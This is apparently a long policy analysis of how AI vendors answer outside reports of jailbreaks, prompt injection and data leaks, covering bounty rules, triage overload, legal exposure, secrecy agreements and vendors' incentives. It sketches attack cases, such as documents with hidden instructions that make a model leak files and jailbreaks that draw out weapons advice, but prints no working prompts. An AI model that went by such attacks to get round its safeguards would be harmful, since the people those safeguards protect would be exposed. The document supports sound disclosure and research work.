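Anthropic's rules explain part of what the reporter describes. Its HackerOne policy covers technical vulnerabilities in its systems, so HackerOne would be expected to dismiss a jailbreak report. The reporter also judges Anthropic by its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which mostly doesn't apply. That policy sets out how the company reports flaws it finds in other people's software, and states that it does not generally cover reports made to Anthropic. Neither point explains why there would be no reply from the address meant for such reports. If the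 claim is true, the case resembles that of Barton-Cooper, who got an automated reply from xAI, except that a person at Anthropic did write back.

| Report | First human reply | Classification | Fix, and who confirms it | Payment | Evidence beyond the finder's word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch, ChatGPT's crawler | From Bugcrowd, no confirmed date | None announced | January 2025, Flesch's retest | None reported | None |
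| PromptArmor, OpenAI's log page | From Bugcrowd, November 2025 | "Not applicable", later valid | Under way in January 2026, OpenAI | None reported | None |
| May 2025, apparent leak from OpenAI | 16 July 2025 | A bug, but no leak | Live by 16 July 2025, OpenAI | None reported | None |
| Uzonyi, apparent leak from ChatGPT | No confirmed date | "Not reproducible", later P1 | Resolved by July 2026, OpenAI | $2,000 | Bugcrowd's record of the rating, status and payment |
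| Malinor, Claude jailbreak | 27 February 2026 | Feedback, then passed to a security team | None, according to the reporter | None reported | None |

In the first three cases, the company itself responded only after the researcher had gone public. These cases may not be typical, because reports that get a prompt answer are less likely to be written up.

### The flood of machine-written reports

Companies and platforms can reasonably attribute some of the silence to receiving far more reports than they used to. Bugcrowd's *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* argues that AI made it easy to write convincing reports without making them easy to check.

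Bugcrowd's queue is relevant because its clients include OpenAI, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Its founder, Casey Ellis, gave figures for 2025 in TechCrunch's *AI slop and fake reports are exhausting some security bug bounties*. The longest public record comes from blog posts by Daniel Stenberg, including *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) and *The pressure*. Stenberg founded curl, a free data-transfer tool that is installed on billions of devices. *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026) covers two platforms that specialise in cryptocurrency, and *AI bug bounty in 2026* (2026) reports figures from HackerOne.

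| Who received the reports | Period | Change in volume | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugcrowd | 2025 | 500 more a week | No significant rise in weak reports yet |
| curl | 2025 | More than double earlier years | Under 5% confirmed, down from over 15% |
| HackerOne | Year to March 2026 | Up 76% | 25% valid, unchanged |
| Bugcrowd | Three weeks around March 2026 | Queue up 334% | Growth almost entirely in weak reports |
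| curl | Spring 2026 | About double 2025 | 15–16% confirmed |
| HackenProof | December 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 times, to about 6,100 a month | No figure |
| Immunefi | First nine months of 2026 | Up 136% on a year earlier | No figure |

HackerOne's increase included more valid reports, by the numbers in *AI bug bounty in 2026*, although that source calls the increase almost entirely noise. If the valid share stayed at 25% while the total rose from 100 reports to 176, the number of valid reports rose from 25 to 44. Triage staff therefore have more invalid reports to discard and more real flaws to handle. In *Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026), Bugcrowd's founder likewise estimates that useful and useless reports both grew about tenfold.

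Curl's experience was similar. Stenberg tried asking reporters to declare their use of AI, banning them and shaming them in public, but none of this stopped the weak reports, according to LWN's account of a talk he gave. He ended curl's bounty in January 2026. By April he no longer considered junk reports a problem, but he was spending nearly all his days on detailed reports, many of which described real bugs. Removing the payment may have driven away the people who were guessing, or their AI tools may have improved.

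Google was still having trouble with invalid reports in the autumn of 2026. On 1 October it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software. It blamed automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", in a statement quoted by TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026). The pause doesn't cover Google's other bounties, and Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* (2026) adds that reports already submitted are unaffected.

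Duplicate reports add to reviewers' workload, because someone has to read each one closely enough to recognise it as a duplicate. Clemens Lang, an engineer at the software company Red Hat, writes in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that independent groups using language models now report the same flaw while it is still under embargo. A reviewer who links a new report to one that a colleague wrongly closed may also close the new one for the same reason. This may have happened to Uzonyi's follow-up.

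### How much silence can volume explain?

A small shortage of staff can cause long delays. If a team can check 20 reports a day but receives 25, it will have 500 waiting after 100 days, which is 25 days' work. A high volume of reports can also lead reviewers to reject real ones. When fewer than one report in 20 is real, as at curl in 2025, a reviewer who rejected every report would be right more than 95% of the time. Leong (2026) reports in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* that machine-written submissions hid a serious flaw from Apple.

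But most of the documented silences came too early for the surge in reports to explain them. Flesch wrote in January 2025 and the pseudonymous researcher in May, and that year Ellis told TechCrunch that weak AI reports were not yet a significant problem at Bugcrowd. Curl was unusual, since HackerOne's figures for comparable open-source bounties, including Ruby and Rails, were mostly flat or slightly down. PromptArmor's report reached Bugcrowd about four months before the surge, and reviewers spent more than two weeks on it before reaching the wrong conclusion.

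Teams were already busy before the surge in reports, and their work included sorting through reports that didn't earn a payment. The security company Sophos had paid for 1,343 of the 7,091 reports it had received since late 2017, about 19%, according to its *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*.

The volume of reports is a better explanation for 2026, though the evidence is indirect. The platforms' totals combine many clients, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the number of reports it receives. Malinor's account begins in February, when several platforms say the surge began, but it mostly concerns Anthropic's mailboxes, for which there are no figures. Anthropic recognises the problem when it sends reports to others, and promises to send them at a pace maintainers can handle.

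Platforms have responded by restricting who can submit and by using AI to filter reports. Bugcrowd bans accounts that send ten or more invalid reports, limits those with poor records and requires identity checks for many of its bounties. HackerOne lets AI agents close clear cases of spam and duplication. According to Ng, HackenProof says that AI handles 70% of its submissions without a person and that it aims to reach 85% by the end of 2026. These measures should free people to read the remaining reports. They could also make the mistakes of 2025 more common, because when someone with no track record reports text that no reviewer can reproduce, the report looks much like the spam these systems are built to remove.

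Ellis argues that hiring more triage staff won't solve the problem, because triage is difficult and easy to get wrong. He founded a triage company, so he has a reason to defend its reviewers. But PromptArmor's case supports his argument, because the people there took the time to ask questions before rejecting the report.

The number of reports a company receives is least convincing as an explanation when the company fixes a flaw but doesn't reply. OpenAI did the harder work of fixing ShadowLeak in August 2025 but didn't tell Radware, which had reported it, although that would have taken only a few minutes. The engineers who fixed the flaw may not have known who reported it, particularly if the report came through Bugcrowd, or the company may have worried about liability.

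## What legal risks and secrecy terms do researchers face?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to get harmful answers from a model violates developers' usage policies, so the answers that prove a jailbreak works are also evidence that the researcher broke the vendor's rules. The vendor could close the researcher's account, and the researcher may also fear a lawsuit or a criminal charge. Joining a private jailbreak bounty removes most of this risk, but participants must promise to keep their findings secret.

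### Suspended accounts

Anyone who opens a chatbot account accepts its terms of use, which are a contract. The vendor runs the servers, so it can enforce the terms without a court by refusing access. The usual penalties include suspending the account and banning the researcher's email address, IP address and credit card, according to the Hacking Policy Council, a group that campaigns for legal protection of security research. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) summarises the council's evidence.

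Few such suspensions are documented. The Copyright Office discusses only two in detail, even though the campaigners had good reason to collect examples for it. In one, researchers comparing jailbreaks left Ernie, the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu, out of their main study because it worked best in Chinese and repeated failed attempts led to account suspensions. The same team tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google and did not report any trouble.

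The other example is Midjourney, which makes an image generator. After Reid Southen reported that the generator could reproduce copyrighted material, Midjourney banned him twice and added a threat of legal action to its terms. He opened two more accounts and finished the project. Midjourney banned those too and kept his subscription fees. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* also reports that researchers sometimes open new accounts or use proxy servers to continue after a ban.

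The number of suspensions may understate their effect, because some researchers avoid the risk altogether. In an earlier paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues observe that independent testing is concentrated on Meta's downloadable models. Researchers can run these on their own computers, with no account to lose. Convenience and cost could also explain the preference, but if fear of suspension contributes, hosted products such as ChatGPT get less outside testing than they otherwise would.

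### The request for a copyright exemption

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film disc. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to let researchers study bias in generative AI and share their methods. The Hacking Policy Council, HackerOne and a group of academics supported a broader version covering research into whether AI systems are trustworthy.

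The Register recommended refusing the request, and in October 2024 the Librarian adopted her recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). The Register's main reason was that section 1201 probably doesn't forbid this research. She considered three obstacles that researchers had described.

- **Accounts.** A password is a real access control, and hacking a login system could break the law. But most district courts have held that using valid login details without permission is not circumvention. Opening a new account after a ban therefore doesn't count, even if it breaks the terms of use.
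- **Rate limits.** These restrict how many requests a user can send in a given time. Researchers can often deal with them by pausing between requests, so section 1201 doesn't prevent the research.
- **Safeguards.** The law protects a measure that requires something like a password before it grants access. A chatbot's filters and training require nothing of the kind, and an almost unlimited variety of prompts gets past them.

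The U.S. Copyright Office added that the AI system appears to process a jailbreak like any other prompt. The strings of seemingly random text that Zou and colleagues generated in 2023 came closest to conventional circumvention, but the Office doubted that even these qualified.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a government agency that also advises on these exemptions, agreed about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about one use of jailbreaks. If a researcher tricks a model into revealing its system prompt, which the vendor has trained it not to disclose, the agency would call that circumvention. The distinction is sensible, because a system prompt is existing text the vendor wants to protect, while an answer about weapons is something the model writes on request. The 2024 decision may therefore be less reassuring for research such as Panfilov's on encrypted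 reasoning.

The Register also rejected the argument that fear of section 1201 was discouraging research, because nobody had named a project that this fear had stopped. She thought an exemption might do harm by implying that any test outside it was illegal. She wrote that if a vendor did have a valid claim, all four factors that courts use to judge fair use would favour the researchers.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomes this reasoning because a researcher threatened with a section 1201 lawsuit can now cite it. Harley Geiger, who co-wrote the article, had argued the Hacking Policy Council's case at the hearings, so he had some interest in presenting the Office's refusal as a win. But the Office did accept his side's main legal point. Its reading rests on the evidence presented in 2024, though, and a court could still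 read the law differently.

On 28 October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office grouped the new petitions for its next round of Section 1201 exemptions into ten classes, with the first comments due on 7 December, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). It intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which needs further evidence. The exemption for security research should therefore be renewed, but it requires a lawfully acquired device or the system owner's permission, so it offers little to someone testing a hosted chatbot against the vendor's wishes.

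### Hacking laws and private lawsuits

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids accessing computers without authorisation. Since 2022 the Justice Department's written policy has been not to bring charges under this law for good-faith security research, according to *Policy Pulse*. The department also wrote to the Copyright Office in support of legal protection for AI research. Prosecution over an honest jailbreak report therefore seems unlikely.

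The policy refers to security research, however, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that this may not include tests for discrimination, inaccuracy or toxic answers. Making a model leak a password is probably covered, but a researcher who shows that it rejects job applicants by ethnicity has a weaker claim to protection.

The policy also binds only prosecutors, and companies can sue under the same law. Amazon did so over Comet, Perplexity's web browser, whose AI agent can act for its user on other companies' websites. Amazon won a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set it aside on 4 August. The judges reasoned that a user who directs an agent is the one accessing the website. *Policy Pulse* notes that this leaves responsibility with the person. A researcher who uses an agent to send thousands of test prompts therefore can't blame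 the agent if the tests are unauthorised. The ruling covers only hacking laws, so Amazon can still pursue other claims, including breach of contract.

A court can order published research taken down over trade-secret and contract claims. In July 2026 a federal judge in Georgia ordered the security firm Paradigm Shift Technology and Mario Del Gaudio, a former contractor for Magnet Forensics, to take down an article and code about an iPhone vulnerability. Magnet claimed that the work came from a confidential technique Del Gaudio had seen under contract. Paradigm Shift says its research was independent. The judge found that Magnet was likely to succeed on its trade-secret and contract claims. *Policy Pulse* notes that existing safe harbours deal with hacking laws and do not cover such claims. The case didn't involve AI, and most people who test a chatbot have never worked for its vendor, but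 someone who signs a vendor's non-disclosure agreement takes on a duty the vendor could try to enforce in the same way.

A planned defence to Britain's computer-misuse law would cover about 300 of the country's 69,600 cybersecurity professionals, according to *Policy Pulse*. It would apply only to British nationals with a particular accreditation. They would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability and could not use automated tools. The defence would be nearly useless for testing language models, because a researcher has to repeat an attack to show how often it works.

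### What a safe harbour leaves out

A safe harbour protects only researchers who follow the vendor's rules. Piao and colleagues treat it separately from a policy's compliance requirements, but a researcher who breaks those requirements may lose the protection.

All five vendors in the table below exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary bounties, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave doubt that the usual safe harbours clearly apply to someone who reports one. For prompt injection, a researcher testing OpenAI's agents can at least follow a programme's rules, but the gap in Anthropic's rules makes it harder to judge how far any protection extends.

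| Vendor | Testing that the published rules invite | Where a jailbreak finder stands |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Conventional vulnerabilities and reliable hijacking of agents | Clear permission only in a private programme |
| Anthropic | Conventional vulnerabilities, and cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Clear permission in the cyber programme or a private one |
| Google | Conventional vulnerabilities and three of four kinds of prompt attack | Outside the bounty's scope |
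| Meta | Conventional vulnerabilities | Outside the bounty's scope |
| xAI | Conventional vulnerabilities | Outside the bounty's scope, with an email address for reports |

Researchers can control how they test a model but not always what happens, so they often can't know in advance whether a test will produce an accepted vulnerability or an excluded content problem. Suppose someone gives a model a document with hidden instructions to see whether the model will leak a file. If the file leaks, the result may be an accepted vulnerability. If the model writes instructions for a weapon instead, the result is an excluded content problem. *Policy Pulse* similarly criticizes a law proposed in Latvia, under which a careful researcher could lose protection because a fragile system happened to fail.

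Even a safe harbour that covers jailbreaks may protect researchers only from legal action. In their 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues warned that legal safe harbours "still do not prevent account suspensions". The Copyright Office quoted this warning as a reason to think that a legal exemption would not remove this obstacle. To protect researchers fully, a vendor would have to promise not to sue them or close their accounts. It might reasonably hesitate to promise to keep accounts open, because its automated systems can't easily distinguish a researcher from a criminal trying the same prompts. Registering researchers beforehand would help, but it would exclude people who find a vulnerability by accident.

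### The promise of silence

Anthropic and OpenAI give permission to test their models to people they accept into their private biological bounties, but require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the terms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote, Anthropic forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks outside the programme, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", and the quoted wording sets no end date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who are campaigning against these terms, describe both restrictions as indefinite, and the quotations support that description.

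Because OpenAI's secrecy terms also cover communications, a participant who thinks that OpenAI graded a report unfairly, or took months to answer it, can't publish the exchange to prove it. Much of what is known about slow or mistaken replies comes from researchers who published their correspondence, including Flesch and Guan. The public would probably not find out about similar problems in a private bounty. Critics on the forum Hacker News also objected that participants have no recourse if OpenAI rejects a submission.

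It is less clear whether a participant may warn another affected vendor. A jailbreak that works on Claude might also work on ChatGPT, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the agreements don't clearly permit the finder to tell OpenAI. On a plain reading of Anthropic's terms, OpenAI and government agencies are outside the programme, so the finder would need Anthropic's consent to tell either. Anthropic could consent quickly, and might want to when lives are at risk, but the decision would be Anthropic's.

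Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 requires no such agreement. Finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and the programme explicitly allows them to report the same jailbreak to other vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the programme after the American government acted against Fable 5.

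That explanation is plausible, but there are also practical differences. The questions in the biological bounty are themselves sensitive. A detailed answer about a pathogen also stays dangerous after the jailbreak that produced it stops working, whereas the owner of vulnerable software can often patch it. These are good reasons to keep the questions and answers secret, but they don't explain why a finder can't say, after a fix, that a jailbreak existed.

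### The case for and against secrecy

Secrecy helps while a jailbreak still works on any vendor's model, because an attacker could copy a published prompt and may need only one useful answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and object mainly to secrecy agreements that continue after the danger has passed.

Under permanent secrecy, neither the public nor governments can see how often safeguards fail or how long repairs take. Suppose one vendor received 3 valid universal jailbreaks in a year and fixed each within a week, while another received 60 and left half of them open. If both kept the reports secret, customers would see only similar bounties and assurances. Publishing the number of jailbreaks and the repair times would reveal the difference without giving attackers a prompt. OpenAI did something similar when it disclosed in its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol that government testers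 had found universal jailbreaks.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign a non-disclosure agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", especially when they might not be paid. Her objection applies particularly well to OpenAI's contests for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, where a person who found the second universal jailbreak could receive little or no money and still be unable to discuss it. It applies less well to a researcher who receives the top reward and cares more about the fix than about publishing.

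Secrecy terms can also deter people from reporting vulnerabilities. One Hacker News user wrote that the GPT-5.5 bounty closely matched their interests but that signing a secrecy agreement was a lot to ask. A single comment doesn't show how many capable people stay away. Academics have another reason to hesitate, because they usually need to publish their work.

### One jailbreak and three vendors

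A researcher who finds a jailbreak that gets biological-weapons advice from Claude, and confirms that it also works on ChatGPT and Gemini, has probably already broken all three companies' terms. The researcher may want all three to fix the problem, and may also hope to be paid and to publish a general account afterwards.

| Route | May the researcher warn the other vendors? | May they tell a government? | May they publish after a fix? | Main drawback |
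|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to each vendor directly | Yes | Yes | No bounty agreement prevents it | No payment or clear protection from suspension |
| Anthropic's private biological bounty | Apparently only with consent | Apparently only with consent | Only with consent | Silence continues after a fix |
| OpenAI's private biological bounty | Unclear without consent | Apparently only with consent | Only with consent | Findings and correspondence stay secret |
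| Anthropic's Fable 5 cyber programme | Yes | No agreement prevents it | Yes, after agreeing the timing | Doesn't accept biological jailbreaks, and pays nothing |
| CERT/CC | CERT/CC can notify all three | Yes | Yes, normally after 45 days | Vendors may not answer |
| Posting the prompt online | Everyone sees it | Everyone sees it | Already public | Attackers can use it immediately |

The order in which the researcher acts could decide which companies get a warning. Before signing anything, they can write to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though Google is the hardest to reach because it relies on product feedback. If they join Anthropic's bounty first, they may need Anthropic's permission to contact the other two or to enter the same jailbreak in OpenAI's bounty. A researcher who hopes to collect both rewards has a financial reason to clear this up before submitting anything, since either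 company might refuse to pay for a jailbreak already shared elsewhere.

The vendors could warn each other. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement for its members to share information, and all three companies in this example are members. They want the forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. Without that information, a researcher who tells only Anthropic can't assume that Google will hear about the jailbreak.

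CERT/CC is the best fit for a flaw that affects several vendors, and the researcher keeps the right to publish. Since July 2026, reports made through FLARE-AI, the common reporting form, have gone directly into CERT/CC's process. For a biological jailbreak, the researcher would probably ask CERT/CC to withhold the prompt and to extend its 45-day disclosure deadline if any of the three models were still vulnerable. The researcher might still learn little about the repairs, since CERT/CC's 2025 note on two jailbreaks contains no statement from any of the three companies.

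## What do the differences show about the companies' incentives?

A company that receives a report must decide whether to fix the flaw and whether to tell anyone. The documented cases include every combination. Microsoft fixed three sets of Copilot flaws and issued public identifiers for them. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak without telling Radware, which had reported it. Anthropic warned users about the weakness in its code-review agent but only partly repaired it. OpenAI left the image leak in ChatGPT open for eight months in 2023 and, as far as anyone has reported, did not warn its users.

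### What fixing and telling are worth to a vendor

A simple numerical model helps distinguish the two decisions. It is an illustration with invented figures, and no vendor or researcher is known to use it.

Fixing a flaw pays the vendor when

*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that someone exploits the flaw or makes it public in a way that harms the vendor, and *L* is the vendor's loss if that happens. The fix removes a share *r* of that loss and has a cost *C*, which includes the value of any useful feature the vendor has to give up. Disclosing the flaw benefits the vendor only when the gains from disclosure, beyond those from the fix, exceed the harm from admitting the flaw, which could include bad press, lawsuits and questions from worried customers.

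| | Leak between two customers' accounts | Universal jailbreak for weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exposure | 20% | 1% |
| Vendor's loss if exposed | $50 million | $100 million |
| Share of the loss a fix removes | 95% | 30% |
| Value of the fix to the vendor | $9.5 million | $0.3 million |
| Cost of the fix | $0.5 million | $2 million |
| Further benefit of telling | $0.2 million | $0.1 million |
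| Cost of admission | $1 million | $1 million |
| Result | Silent fix | No fix and no announcement |

With these figures, the vendor fixes the leak and keeps quiet about it, even if it has nothing sinister to hide. Once the servers are safe, an announcement mostly helps customers decide whether to change a password, and the vendor gets little of that benefit.

The jailbreak case is different because most of the harm falls on other people. Suppose the 1% is the chance of an attack that does $5 billion of damage. A fix that removes 30% of this risk is worth $15 million to the public, over seven times what it costs. But victims may never find out which model the attackers used, so the vendor expects to lose only $100 million if the attack happens, or 2% of the damage. The fix would pay for itself only if the vendor bore at least about 13%. The vendor has a financial reason to prevent harm to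 outsiders only to the extent that lawsuits, lost sales or government action make it bear the losses.

The vendor's response can also affect whether a flaw becomes public. If the vendor ignores or rejects a report, the finder may publish it, as Pereira Vieito did after OpenAI rejected his report on the Mac app, but a finder who has signed a non-disclosure agreement probably won't. Secrecy therefore makes it easier for the vendor to leave a flaw unfixed.

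The model leaves out employees who would want to prevent an attack regardless of the effect on the company. It can also fit almost any outcome if one chooses the figures after the outcome is known. It is more useful for comparing two cases that differ mainly in one term. OpenAI published a detailed account of the March 2023 bug that showed users strangers' conversation titles. In 2026, it left Check Point to announce the channel between accounts, which no customer is known to have noticed. In 2023 people already knew something was wrong, so admitting it did OpenAI less harm. Some customers' payment details may also have leaked, which gave OpenAI a stronger reason to tell them.

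### Do companies fix what is easy to fix?

In much of the record, companies quickly close flaws that a setting or a filter can stop and leave alone those that need new research, as they would if ease of repair decided their response. OpenAI blocked the Dropbox engineers' prompt within five days, but the memorised text that the prompt brought out presumably stayed in the model. Vendors' policies also mostly exclude jailbreaks and hallucinations, which nobody knows how to eliminate.

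The image leak doesn't fit the explanation that difficult repairs take longer, because Microsoft closed it with a setting months before OpenAI made even a partial repair. OpenAI may have wanted to keep outside images as a feature, in which case a repair that was easy for its engineers could still have made its product worse. But outsiders can't measure how much a company values a feature, and if losing one counts as difficulty, any delay could be attributed to a difficult repair.

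Companies also sometimes fix a flaw even when they have less reason to call the fix easy. According to Tom's Hardware, the fix that brought Claude Fable 5 back was a single safety filter, tuned to block the one technique that Amazon's researchers had flagged. Anthropic accepted more mistaken refusals in return. If a company can do this within three weeks for a jailbreak it considers minor, difficulty is a weaker excuse for not fixing a serious one.

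How easily a flaw can be repaired doesn't explain why a company stays silent, because a short reply to Barton-Cooper about his chemical weapons report would have been easier than any repair to Grok.

### Does it matter whose property is at risk?

A vendor might act fastest when a flaw threatens the vendor itself, more slowly when it threatens customers, and slowest when it threatens anyone else. The written policies roughly follow this order. None of the policies in Piao and colleagues' survey excluded access to private data, while most of those that mentioned jailbreaks excluded them.

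The reports by Krut and Flesch fit this pattern too. OpenAI quickly patched the flaw Krut reported, which threatened its own cloud network, while Flesch says Bugcrowd refused to pass on his report of a flaw that threatened other people's websites. DeepSeek's statement to CERT/CC likewise addressed the company's own secrets but not the advice on weapons and drugs.

Vendors partly decide for themselves what counts as their property. Anthropic writes that it does not intend to stop people from extracting Claude's system prompts, because it publishes those prompts itself. A report of an extracted prompt therefore has no value to Anthropic, though another company might treat the same finding as a leak of trade secrets.

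The hidden-reasoning reports count against this explanation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wanted to protect the hidden reasoning that Green reported on in May 2026, yet the attacks stopped working only after Panfilov and colleagues had recovered other people's passwords. OpenAI also offers more for a universal biological jailbreak than for most critical vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, although the victims of a biological attack would probably have no connection to the company. Ownership seems to explain which reports an ordinary security channel accepts better than what a company will pay for once it has decided that a danger is serious.

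### The fear of creating a record

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a company may avoid answering a report because the answer could later help someone sue it.

Negligence is the part of American tort law that most obviously applies. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, including people who have never been its customers. Someone injured in an attack would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure helped to cause the injury.

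The company could answer that a criminal caused the harm. Courts now tend to accept this defence only if the company could not have foreseen the misuse. A jailbreak report is therefore dangerous to the company, because it shows that someone described the method on a certain date, perhaps with screenshots of the result. If the company investigated, its notes might also show that staff thought the method serious, discussed a fix and postponed it. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that companies could avoid investigating or documenting risks, for fear that "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence".

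Companies have some reason to worry about what a court might see. In May 2026 Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reported that the diary of OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had come out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and that the family of a school shooting victim was suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had advised the shooter. Plaintiffs may also present a company's own AI policy as a duty it set itself and then failed to meet, according to Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication. For example, if a vendor promises to answer every jailbreak report within three days and misses that deadline, a plaintiff could cite the promise against it.

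Barton-Cooper and Gleave take this argument further and conclude that a lab has a perverse incentive to leave a jailbreak report unacknowledged. Their conclusion is weaker than the original argument, because a company that never investigates a risk may have no record of it, while a report leaves a record even if the company ignores it. The finder keeps the email, the screenshots and often a dated automated receipt. Barton-Cooper has such a receipt from xAI.

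Ignoring the report may even leave the company worse off than investigating it and making an imperfect repair, because a plaintiff could say that the company was warned and did nothing. Fathom, which publishes a newsletter on AI law, describes thousands of lawsuits that accuse social media platforms of not adopting available and feasible safety measures. A plaintiff could make the same kind of claim about a reported jailbreak that the vendor could have dealt with by adding a filter. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects some courts to regard misuse as foreseeable, particularly where warnings or safeguards were inadequate.

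Staying silent also does little to help a company argue that misuse was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that many experts warn of serious misuse and that many AI companies acknowledge the possibility. A company that runs a bounty for biological jailbreaks would struggle to claim that it had not foreseen one. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that documenting risk management can make AI development both safer and cheaper. It reasons that voluntary safety standards already carry legal force because American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable. On this view, records showing that staff tested a report and fixed the problem are part of the company's legal defence.

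Fear of liability explains silent fixes better than it explains unanswered emails. A careful lawyer might well tell a company to fix the flaw, thank the researcher in one sentence and admit nothing about who was at risk, but probably wouldn't tell it to ignore its safety mailbox. This explanation fits OpenAI's repair of ShadowLeak and the absence of advisories about the three coding agents that Guan tested.

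Other cases are hard to reconcile with this theory. Microsoft works under the same American laws, yet it publicly gave its highest severity rating to a flaw that exposed companies' email. Anthropic gave Guan's report a written rating of 9.4 out of 10. OpenAI and Anthropic both run biological bounties that produce dated, graded evidence of jailbreaks, which is the kind of record they would avoid if the theory were right.

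The threat of a lawsuit may also be too remote to affect the people who answer reports. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, victims may not discover that AI contributed to the harm, a final judgment can take years or decades, and a company can't pay more than it is worth. These limits reduce the company's expected loss from a catastrophe, which weakens its reasons both to hide a report and to act on it.

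### The dispute over Illinois bill SB 3444

Barton-Cooper and Gleave base their claim that liability worries AI companies on a bill that Senator Bill Cunningham filed in Illinois on 4 February 2026. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" caused by its model if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026).

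These harms included the death or serious injury of 100 or more people and property damage of more than $1 billion, even when a model had helped someone to use chemical or biological weapons. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, Munis (2026) reports that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill was "setting the bar very low", since liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on the defendant's state of mind. Another law professor, Gabriel Weil, called the approach "pretty indefensible". OpenAI's spokesperson said the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

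The bill could have changed how much a vulnerability report mattered as evidence in court. Under negligence law, a plaintiff can win by showing that the company should have known about a danger. To prove recklessness, the plaintiff would usually have to show that the company knew of a serious danger and disregarded it. An email that reached the right team would be some of the best available evidence that the company knew. A company would then have had more reason to act on the reports its staff had read, but also to limit how many reached them.

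In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". According to Transformer, she said that OpenAI had testified for the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and that the company had been silent on the safe harbour. Her account is difficult to accept in full, because the bill's official synopsis begins with protection from liability, OpenAI's spokesperson had defended the bill's approach in April, and the bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI".

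OpenAI and Anthropic then both endorsed a stricter bill, SB 315. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the law makes Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The company might have changed its mind, or it might have noticed how unpopular the first bill was.

The dispute shows that OpenAI was willing to support a limit on its liability for catastrophes, but not that anyone there ignored a report for that reason. The best-documented unanswered jailbreak report went to xAI, which was not part of the dispute. Malinor claims that Anthropic, which opposed the limit from the start, gave no substantive answer to a serious jailbreak report for 94 days, though this is unconfirmed.

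### Reputation

Companies market their models partly on safety, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers like to boast when a model withstands outside testing. A company that cares about its image would be expected to respond quickly to bad publicity, play down the severity of reports and avoid announcing its own flaws.

Good evidence supports the first part. OpenAI encrypted the Mac app's conversations after The Verge asked about them, and reopened PromptArmor's report after PromptArmor published its findings. It explained the apparent leak of transcripts the morning after the researcher warned the public.

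In Gleave's experience at FAR.AI, labs listen to reports but contest their severity. Anthropic publicly disputed a claim that someone had jailbroken Fable 5. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* says that buyers in regulated industries weigh safety claims heavily, so even a disputed jailbreak can affect a sale. But companies also dispute claims that are wrong, and the article notes that neither side in such disputes usually offers much that others can reproduce.

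Publicity didn't always lead to a quick fix, since the image leak stayed open for months after it became public. Companies also sometimes disclose bad news, as OpenAI did in its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol.

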